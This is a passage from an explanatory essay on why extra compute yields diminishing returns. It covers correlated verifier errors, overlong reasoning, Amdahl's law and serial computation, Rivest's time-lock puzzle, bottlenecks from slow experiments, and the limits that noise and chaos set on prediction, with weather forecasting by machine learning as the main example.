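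A second check tends to help less than the first, because the wrong answers that pass one check are often the most plausible ones and so are likely to pass the next. If the two checks' errors were independent, the second should also multiply the odds of a correct answer by 20, raising accuracy in the earlier example from 69% to 98%.

Iyengar tested this with eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. Taking the majority of nine such judgements raised both figures slightly, to 53.4% and 95.5%, and barely changed the success rate. On graduate-level science questions, however, where the judges' errors were less alike, nine judgements with 64 samples per question raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage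 points.

Adding more tests can fail to help for the same reason. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote its own tests for programming tasks, and the tests all shared the same false premise. The number of candidate programs stayed at 64 while the number of tests rose from 5 to 30. On one benchmark, the extra tests made almost no difference to how often the system overlooked a correct program, and on another they helped only modestly.

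Developers have better ways to use compute for checking. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a model judges long tasks more accurately when it uses a finer scoring scale, repeats its evaluation and scores each criterion separately. The error rate f depends on the verifier, so developers may be able to lower it and raise the limit.

### Longer reasoning

A system can also spend more compute on one long attempt. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. But no outside verifier confirms when the model has reached the right answer, so the model may continue and replace that answer with a wrong one.

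*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the prompt describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements.

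The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. R1's accuracy fell only when the researchers left the length of its reasoning up to the model. They didn't see the same drop when they set a reasoning budget, so R1's longest answers may have been long because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Claude's accuracy fell in both setups. The researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect and found no such fall on standard arithmetic tests.

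Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the same problem on existing benchmarks, mostly questions about images. They interrupted the model's reasoning after every step and made it answer immediately. If the model had always stopped at its first correct answer, its accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher on average. Nobody can use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing the correct answer.

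It may also exaggerate the problem. A model that wavers between answers will sometimes hit the right one by chance, and the rule, like coverage, counts every such hit as a success. The researchers reply that lucky hits should be most common in multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer in only 11% of those, compared with 24% of open questions. This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show that all of the 10 points are achievable. Simply making the models stop earlier saved compute but didn't prevent these losses.

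The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes accuracy as often rising with the length of reasoning and then falling. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the same pattern, with repetitive output at great lengths. The length at which accuracy peaks differs between models. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), one model kept benefiting from extra reasoning for longer than another of the same size. Better training may therefore move the peak, and results from 2025 models are a poor guide to where it lies for the strongest models of late 2026.

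### Formal proof

In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so f is effectively zero. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for any p above zero, as long as some correct proofs pass. If the checker fails to accept a correct proof, perhaps because it runs out of time, the system just needs more attempts.

Drawing more samples therefore solves more problems. When Brown and colleagues had models write Lean proofs for 130 competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat GPT-4o's single-attempt score by making more attempts. Search can go well beyond human ability in such a field because people don't have to recognise a good proof themselves.

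However, reliable checking doesn't make proofs easy to find. The expected number of attempts is 1/(p·t), so a model that writes a correct proof once in a billion tries needs about a billion attempts. If the checker only accepted or rejected whole proofs, and the model had no way to favor promising ideas, the search would again be black-box. Lean helps by showing which step failed, and a trained model's first guesses are already far better than chance.

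Most questions aren't written in formal language, so they have to be translated before a proof checker can be used on them. Brown and colleagues suggest having software translate informal mathematics into Lean, but, as with the ETH proofs, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If the translation is wrong for one problem in 20, the system will fail on those problems however many proofs it tries.

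## Problems that must be solved one step after another

Extra processors allow more work to be done at once, but they finish a particular job sooner only if parts of it can run at the same time. With enough computers, generating 1,000 candidate answers takes no longer than generating one. Other jobs are harder to divide. Ten ovens can bake ten cakes in an hour, but they can't bake one cake in six minutes.

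### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes an hour on one processor and a share s of the work has to happen in sequence. The rest splits evenly among N processors. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N hours, so the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The part of a job that must be done one step after another limits how much extra processors can speed it up. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If 5% of a one-hour job is serial, 1,000 processors finish it in 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 hours, or just over three minutes, a speed-up of 19.6. Infinitely many processors would still need three minutes for the serial part, a speed-up of 20.

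| Serial share | 10 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. An animation studio, for example, could render a much longer film. If 1,000 processors run for an hour, with three minutes spent on the serial part and 57 on parallel work, they do about 950 times as much as one processor could in that hour.

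A faster processor or a better method can also shorten the serial part. Cutting it from three minutes to 18 seconds would raise the maximum speed-up from 20 times to 200 times.

### Problems with no known parallel shortcut

It is often hard to tell how much of a job must be done one step after another. Half a million processors can add up a million numbers in 20 rounds, by each adding one pair, then adding pairs of the results, and so on, even though the job looks like a chain of 999,999 additions.

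*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition from complexity theory to separate parallel problems from inherently serial ones. A problem is parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n and a total number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, where n is the size of the input. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. For an input of a million items, (log2 n)² is only about 400. If no such network exists, the problem is inherently serial.

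The main candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method is to go through the gates in order. If a million gates form one long chain, this takes a million steps, and nobody knows a general way to skip any large part of them.

The circuit value problem is P-complete. This means it belongs to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If the circuit value problem had a fast parallel solution, every problem in P would have one too. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, but nobody has proved this, and Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption.

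With an unlimited number of processors, we could avoid working through the steps in order by having each processor guess the whole sequence of intermediate results and check every step at once. But if each of 100 steps has two possible results, this takes up to 2^100 guesses.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Researchers usually measure compute as a total number of operations, whether the operations run in parallel or in sequence. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the difference matters because, for many machine learning problems, more parallel computation isn't enough and further progress needs longer chains of sequential operations. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial.

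The clearest example is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all update together at every step. Each cell's new value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Rule 110 is a table of just eight entries, but with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation, so there is probably no general shortcut for predicting its later steps.

A problem can be described step by step without being serial. In the cellular automaton rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. To find a cell's value after 1,024 steps, you only need to check whether the cells 1,024 places to its left and right differed at the start.

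Predicting the motion of many interacting bodies is hard for much the same reason as predicting rule 110. Billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls can act as logic gates, so a method that could predict any such system could evaluate any circuit. The third kind of problem is making a series of decisions. Liu and colleagues construct artificial decision problems in which even finding a nearly optimal choice requires serial computation.

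Their case is weakest for the fourth kind, answering mathematical questions. They point out that a school word problem is a network of arithmetic steps, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete in general. But most school problems have only a few steps, so a result about very long chains barely applies to them. They also cite data from four mathematics benchmarks, on which longer reasoning beat majority voting over many short attempts with the same amount of compute. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the accuracy of voting levels off anyway when a model's most common answer is wrong.

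In a more direct experiment they cite, a neural network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid body better than a far larger one with four layers of 4,096 units.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns worst cases. A parallel method might solve most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation is usually a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in order. So the hypothesis is a reason to expect some plateaus when developers add only parallel compute, but it doesn't predict where they will occur.

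### What a network of fixed depth can do

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. A model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Theorists have shown that, with limited numerical precision, a single pass through such a network can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If a problem needs longer and longer chains of steps as it grows, a single pass must fail at some size.

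In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on how many simple operations Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence during one pass over a text. For the largest model, they found a limit of 11,322 + 20·log2(T) operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text raises this limit by only 20 operations, whereas a serial task that is twice as long needs about twice as many steps.

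A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the last one's result. By writing 1,000 tokens, the Gemma model could carry out up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence. Writing more tokens takes longer, because the model must finish each one before it can start the next.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested this on small transformers with a family of tasks, including tracking the order of several objects through a long series of swaps. Models that wrote out their steps were always right, however long the input. Once the input was too long for the network's depth, models that didn't write out their steps fell to the best score that shallow computation allows. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy dropped to chance, so the models were using them.

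These tasks aren't inherently serial by the definition above. Processors can combine swaps in pairs, just as they can add numbers in pairs, so the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. A network of fixed depth therefore fails even on some problems that are easy to parallelise.

Transformers also find shortcuts. To tell whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a person might go along the row and switch between "odd" and "even" at each 1, while a network can count all the 1s at once. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes such shortcuts as common and as one reason transformers do so well despite their limits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps improved results only on P-complete tasks, not on tasks that shallow circuits can solve.

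Repeating a computation doesn't always add useful depth, though. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if each round is a shallow computation, even infinitely many rounds can't solve an inherently serial problem whose answer has a fixed size. The rounds converge on a result that a fixed number of rounds can already approximate. In one set of experiments they cite, image quality stopped improving after about 300 rounds.

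### A puzzle designed to take 35 years

In 1999 Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, set a puzzle that was supposed to take 35 years to solve, however many computers people used. The solution would open a time capsule at his laboratory.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to encrypt a message so that it can't be read until a set time has passed. A short key would not ensure this, because N computers can search for the key N times as fast as one. The authors wanted a task that, like pregnancy, can't be finished sooner by dividing the work.

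The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a fixed number n and keeps the remainder, then squares the remainder, and so on. *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles*, a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, gives a small example with n = 253 and ten squarings. The first two results are 4 and 16. The third is 3, because 16² = 256, which is 3 more than 253. The tenth is 71. In the real puzzle, n has 616 digits and the solver has to do 79,685,186,856,218 squarings.

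Rivest could calculate the answer quickly because he knew the two primes whose product is n. In the small example, 253 = 11 × 23, and the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. Ten squarings give 2^1,024, so the remainder is the same as for 2^144. In the real puzzle, this trick replaces 80 trillion squarings with about 2,000. Anyone who could factor n, for example with a large quantum computer, could use it too. Nobody has found another shortcut or proved that none exists.

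Rivest explains where the 35 years came from in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings a second and would have taken about 840 years to solve the puzzle at that speed. But he assumed that the solver would keep upgrading as computers got 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that.

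The puzzle lasted only 20 years. According to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computation. He used an ordinary PC processor and a free software library for large-number arithmetic. This works out to about 780,000 squarings a second, roughly ten times the speed that Rivest's assumptions implied for 2019.

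A team called Cryptophage solved the puzzle 25 days later, after only two months of computation. The team used a new squaring algorithm and a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task. Each squaring took 70 nanoseconds, or about 14 million squarings a second, according to the library users' discussion *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*.

Fabrot and Cryptophage both did every squaring. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest comments that the basic challenge "remains unbroken", but that each squaring took far fewer resources than he had predicted. The puzzle did stop people from finishing sooner by adding computers, but it was a poor clock because the time needed for each of its fixed number of steps could change.

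Rivest set a replacement puzzle in 2019, which should last until at least 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. The new puzzle has about 1,000 times as many steps as the original and uses larger numbers, according to *CSAIL2019 Crypto-Puzzle Solver Architecture* (2023). At Cryptophage's speed, it would take well over 150 years to solve.

### Neurons and chips

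Rivest's puzzle is about as serial as a problem can be, yet computers are far better at it than people. Squaring a 616-digit number by the school method takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications, so a person doing one every second without a break would need more than four days for a single squaring.

A serial problem has a minimum number of steps, but anyone who does each step faster finishes sooner. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps that must follow one another. A person who takes ten seconds per step needs about 28 hours, while a machine that works 100 times as fast needs about 17 minutes. Using a thousand people or a thousand copies of the machine would not shorten either time.

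Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas the clock in a computer chip ticks billions of times. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people can recognise an object in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in sequence. The brain therefore has to do most of that work in parallel.

AI's advantage over people in thinking speed is much smaller than the difference in clock speed between computer chips and neurons. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others each time it fires, while a language model needs thousands of operations in sequence to produce one token and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei estimates that AI systems work about 10 to 100 times as fast as people. They could read a page in a couple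 of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

This advantage may not grow as quickly as compute does. Chip clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s, and most of the growth in compute has come from running more operations in parallel. A laboratory with a thousand times more chips may finish an inherently serial task hardly any sooner. Speed on such a task could plateau, but probably well above human speed.

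### Waiting for the world

Amodei argues that we should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, much as economists think about the returns to labour or land. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence adds little when a project has to wait for something else, such as for cells to grow.

Progress in biology often depends on slow experiments. Amodei notes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. Many experiments also have to be done one after another, because researchers need the result of one to design the next. He believes some of these rounds are unavoidable, since people can't work out everything by logic alone.

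Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a project has 20 rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and four weeks of waiting for cells to grow, for a total of 160 weeks. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in just under 81 weeks. Even a more intelligent AI could not finish in under 80 weeks without changing the experiments.

One way to reduce the number of successive steps is to test more things in each round. Suppose a laboratory wants the lowest of 1,024 doses that has an effect, and each test takes a week. If it runs one test a week and halves the range each time, it needs ten weeks. With 31 tests a week it needs two, because the first round narrows the range to 32 doses and the second finds the right one. With 1,023 tests it needs one week, and no design can be faster because a single test takes that long.

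Simulations, or tests on cells instead of animals, can shorten the wait for results. Amodei expects AI to develop such substitutes, though somebody has to check that they predict what happens in people. This is hardest for ageing. A blood test meant to predict how long people will live might save decades in later trials, but checking it properly for the first time could take years.

More effective treatments can also be tested in smaller trials. The random error in a trial's result shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many. Amodei says that clinical trials are slow in large part because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The Covid vaccines worked very well and were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

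Amodei predicts that AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and this prediction rests mostly on working on more discoveries at once. A field could make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each took as long as before, as long as most of the important ones are independent. Extra projects help much less when each discovery depends on the last. Amodei thinks that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

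One of his examples suggests that a discovery can be delayed by the lack of an idea rather than by a slow experiment. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a single, carefully chosen case, though, and many other discoveries may have depended on slow experiments that nobody could have skipped.

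A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident these delays can't be shortened or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around most obstacles over time, but not around physical laws. They disagree about how quickly this would happen, and neither has data on it.

### Experiments in AI research

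AI researchers may have to wait for a model to finish training before they find out whether an idea worked, and training a large model can take months. Training is partly serial because each adjustment to the network starts from the result of the last. Developers can use more examples for each adjustment, but beyond a certain number, extra examples hardly improve the adjustment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra thinking can replace compute without limit, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how much research gets done.

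For example, at an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs equally important, research effort is

1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

where K is compute and L is thinking, both relative to today. This has the same form as Amdahl's law. If K stays at 1, even infinitely many AI researchers can only double the total effort.

Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got two very different estimates of the elasticity. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the largest models became more expensive. Counting such experiments instead of raw compute gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

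The data aren't enough to tell which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

More recent work hasn't produced a firm figure either. Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the strength of AI's self-improvement loop, list several shortages that could weaken it, including shortages of experimental compute, data and human research taste. They add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute, and that power supplies and funding may limit this growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage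 of experiments stops the process.

If small experiments predict large ones well enough that researchers can use models a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck. The advantage would have to keep growing, for instance because AI became steadily better than people at predicting a large model's behavior from experiments on small ones.

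## Noise, chaos and missing information

Researchers run slow experiments because they can't work everything out from what they already know. The same limit applies to computers, since more computation won't supply an answer that the available data don't determine.

### The best possible guess

Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 70% of the time, and past tosses give no clue about the next one. Someone who always guesses heads will be right 70% of the time in the long run. Heads is the better guess on every toss, so no predictor can do better, and the remaining 30% is called the irreducible error.

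People often do worse. In psychology experiments, many volunteers guess each outcome about as often as it occurs. With this coin, they would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A machine could beat them by 12 percentage points, but it could only tie with a person who always guessed heads.

More generally, let x be the information a predictor receives and y the outcome. An ideal predictor picks the most probable outcome given x, so the best possible accuracy is

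the average, over all x, of the largest P(y | x)

This ceiling depends on what x contains. Suppose x includes a film of each toss that reveals the result half the time and nothing the other half. The best accuracy rises to ½ × 100% + ½ × 70% = 85%, so the irreducible error falls from 30% to 15% even though the coin is the same.

More computation on the old data could not have done this, because no calculation can distinguish two tosses that land differently if the predictor has the same data for both.

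Data can also look like noise when they aren't. An encrypted message seems random to anyone without the key, but the encrypted text may contain enough information to recover the message. The codebreaker then has the information but lacks the computing power or method to use it. A record of failed predictions looks much the same whether the data are noise or contain a pattern that hasn't been found.

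### The constant in language-model scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Even an ideal predictor has some loss if the next token is uncertain. For the 70% coin, the lowest possible average is the coin's entropy, −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a saturating curve to their losses:

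loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The floor, E, estimates the entropy of the text itself. The original fit gave E as 1.69, the loss of a predictor choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the paper, refitted the formula and got about 1.82, or about 6.2 equally likely tokens.

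Both figures are uncertain, like any floor fitted to past scores. They also apply only to one mixture of texts and a limited length of preceding text.

Direct estimates of the entropy of language are inconclusive. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) notes that they depend heavily on the text chosen, and that Claude Shannon's method of having people guess letters is imprecise for long passages. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), the estimates also converge extremely slowly.

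The floor may even be zero. *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* found that the entropy per letter in two books fell roughly as 1/√n for passages of n letters. If this continued indefinitely, a passage four times as long would hold only twice as much information, and the entropy per letter would approach zero. But the calculations covered passages of at most 26 letters. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) also couldn't rule out zero for written English.

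Language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago, so they are closer to this floor than people are. The floor doesn't limit what models can do, though, because much of the remaining uncertainty is about arbitrary choices, such as the name a novelist gives a character. Guessing those correctly wouldn't make a model better at mathematics.

### Errors that double at a fixed rate

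In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow until the states have little in common. A small gap in the data therefore becomes a large one. In the simpler form of chaos, errors double at a fixed rate, and a forecast is useful for a time of

d × log2(Δ/δ)

where d is the doubling time, δ the error in the first measurement and Δ the largest error the forecaster can accept. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides δ by 1,000. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, this adds about ten doubling times. To add another ten, the forecaster has to improve the measurements a further thousandfold. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, point out that in principle this kind of forecast has no final limit, but that the logarithm severely restricts the practical gain.

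How much this matters depends on the doubling time. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors take millions of years to grow much, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Errors grow far faster in pinball. In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the machine's round disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

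### When small scales disturb large ones

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a more severe form of chaos, in which some fluids with many scales of motion can be forecast only a finite time ahead, however accurate the first measurement. Smaller motions change faster, so a forecaster who misses a gust soon gets the nearby thunderstorm wrong, then the larger weather system around it.

Suppose errors in features half the size of the largest weather systems take four days to spoil the forecast of those systems. In Lorenz's theory, the time for each such step is proportional to the feature's size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the forecaster's measurements miss only infinitely small features, the total time is

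4 + 4 × 0.63 + 4 × 0.63² + … = 4/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 10.8 days

The table compares this with the simpler form of chaos, in which every step takes the same four days. The four-day figure is only for illustration.

| Size of the features that the measurements miss | Horizon if every step takes four days | Horizon in Lorenz's theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 of the largest | 4 days | 4 days |
| 1/8 | 12 days | 8.1 days |
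| 1/64 | 24 days | 10.1 days |
| 1/512 | 36 days | 10.6 days |
| Infinitely small | No limit | 10.8 days |

*Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* explains that the largest scale dominates the sum. In this example, the three largest steps account for three-quarters of the horizon, so observing ever smaller gusts soon adds almost nothing to it.

The power 2/3 depends on how a fluid's energy is spread over scales. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so small features have a large k. If the energy at each k is proportional to k^(−n), each step takes a time proportional to k^((n−3)/2), according to *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024). The steps shrink as in the table when n = 5/3, but when n = 3 they all take the same time and the horizon has no limit.

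The real atmosphere has a slope close to 3 at the scale of large weather systems and about 5/3 below a few hundred kilometres. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines two-dimensional equations with a 5/3 slope at the larger scale. If the measured slopes are right, the gains from finer observations should start to shrink only below a few hundred kilometres, but the horizon would still be finite. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) disagrees more fundamentally, arguing from idealised two-dimensional flow that interactions between many scales can make large-scale motion more predictable.

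The series is a scaling argument, not a proof. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* links the question of whether the equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Real air also has viscosity, a kind of internal friction that smooths out the tiniest motions. Below that scale, errors grow at a fixed rate again, so an extremely precise measurement could in theory extend the forecast. Valadão and colleagues give a formula for the precision required. For a wind of 10 metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, gaining just 100 seconds would require an initial error of less than about 10^(−13,700) of the wind speed. The random motion of the air's molecules sets a limit long before that precision is reached.

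Viscosity also complicates the idea that a butterfly's wings can cause a distant tornado. In the simplified fluid model that Valadão and colleagues simulated, a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies shrank before it grew, and it could become too small to distinguish from the random motion of molecules.

### The two-week limit

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory shows that forecasts must decay but not how fast. Estimates of the rate come mostly from computer models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks.

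Later estimates are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study in which reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, two runs of the same detailed model from almost identical states stopped diverging after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend some forecast skill to about 23 days, because the random errors partly cancel.

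These numbers are based on different definitions of skill, so they aren't estimates of a single quantity. The paired runs also show how fast two runs of the same model diverge. If the model's small-scale motions are unrealistic, its predictability horizon may not match the real atmosphere's.

Chaos limits forecasts of particular days more than it limits forecasts of averages. Nobody can say a year ahead whether it will rain in London on 3 July, but past records give a good estimate of the chance of rain.

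### What machine learning has gained

Traditional weather models calculate the motion of the air from physical equations. Newer ones are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have found them more accurate than the best physical models for up to ten days, on common measures such as average error. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

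In DeepMind's own evaluation, its GenCast model, which produces a range of possible forecasts, did better than the leading physical system on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time. That percentage doesn't measure how much better the forecasts were. Lower average error also doesn't guarantee better forecasts of rare events. Some machine-learning models produce overly smooth forecasts that underestimate extreme wind and rain, and they have trouble with extremes unlike any in their training data.

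These gains are within the two-week limit. A common test compares the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, and counts a forecast as useful while their correlation is above 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a leading neural network, were useful by this test up to 9.3 days ahead.

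### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

When researchers make tiny changes to the starting state of a detailed physical weather model, the differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Smaller changes grow faster at first, as Lorenz's theory implies. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid early growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this for other machine-learning models, in which small errors grew at the same rate whatever their size, a simpler and less severe form of chaos.

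Chen and colleagues tested four newer models designed to generate a range of forecasts. At wavelengths of around 400 kilometres, forecasts from the hybrid model NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the spread in the physical model's forecasts, and that spread should have grown quickly but didn't. The other three models started with about as much spread as they could have at that scale, so this part of the test couldn't show whether they would amplify a tiny error. All the forecasts also started from one date in June 2021.

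Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the butterfly effect is missing because the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In models trained on every variable at every time step, errors grew rapidly, as they do in Lorenz 96 itself, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

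A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. With the one-hour network instead of the 24-hour one, errors grew more like those in physical models, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The one-hour network also has to be applied 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the drop. The toy system is better evidence of the trade-off, because some of the models trained on it differed only in whether their training data included the fast variables.

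The researchers also trained a network to infer the weather of earlier days from today's. It was useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a similar network that made forecasts. Working backwards this far should be almost impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction destroys information about earlier motions and small errors grow very quickly when a physical model runs in reverse. The result suggests that the networks learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

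A smoother model can forecast well because the network learns the average effect of small motions without tracking them. But those motions still disturb the real weather, so the slow growth of errors inside these models isn't evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim to have found forecast skill far beyond two weeks. They took forecasts from GraphCast, another DeepMind weather model, for 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error against the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset that they optimised over 32 days, forecasts passed the 0.6 test for 27.5 days and were still measurably better than the originals at 33 days.

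The method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict, so it can't produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting states in real time. They claim that these states exist, and think this would be hard to explain if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks.

The adjustments may correct GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the data. When the researchers gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which accounts for some of the difference. The adjustments also formed a coherent pattern of stronger air circulation in the tropics, and other evidence suggests that the reanalysis underestimates this circulation. At least some of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting errors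 in the data.

That doesn't mean better instruments could give us month-long forecasts. Once small errors in GraphCast start growing, they double about once a day. Between day 3 and day 30, a small enough error would grow by a factor of about 2^27, or 130 million. A starting state that works for a month must therefore be far more precise than any weather instrument can measure. The researchers had to switch to arithmetic with more digits to optimise beyond 14 days.

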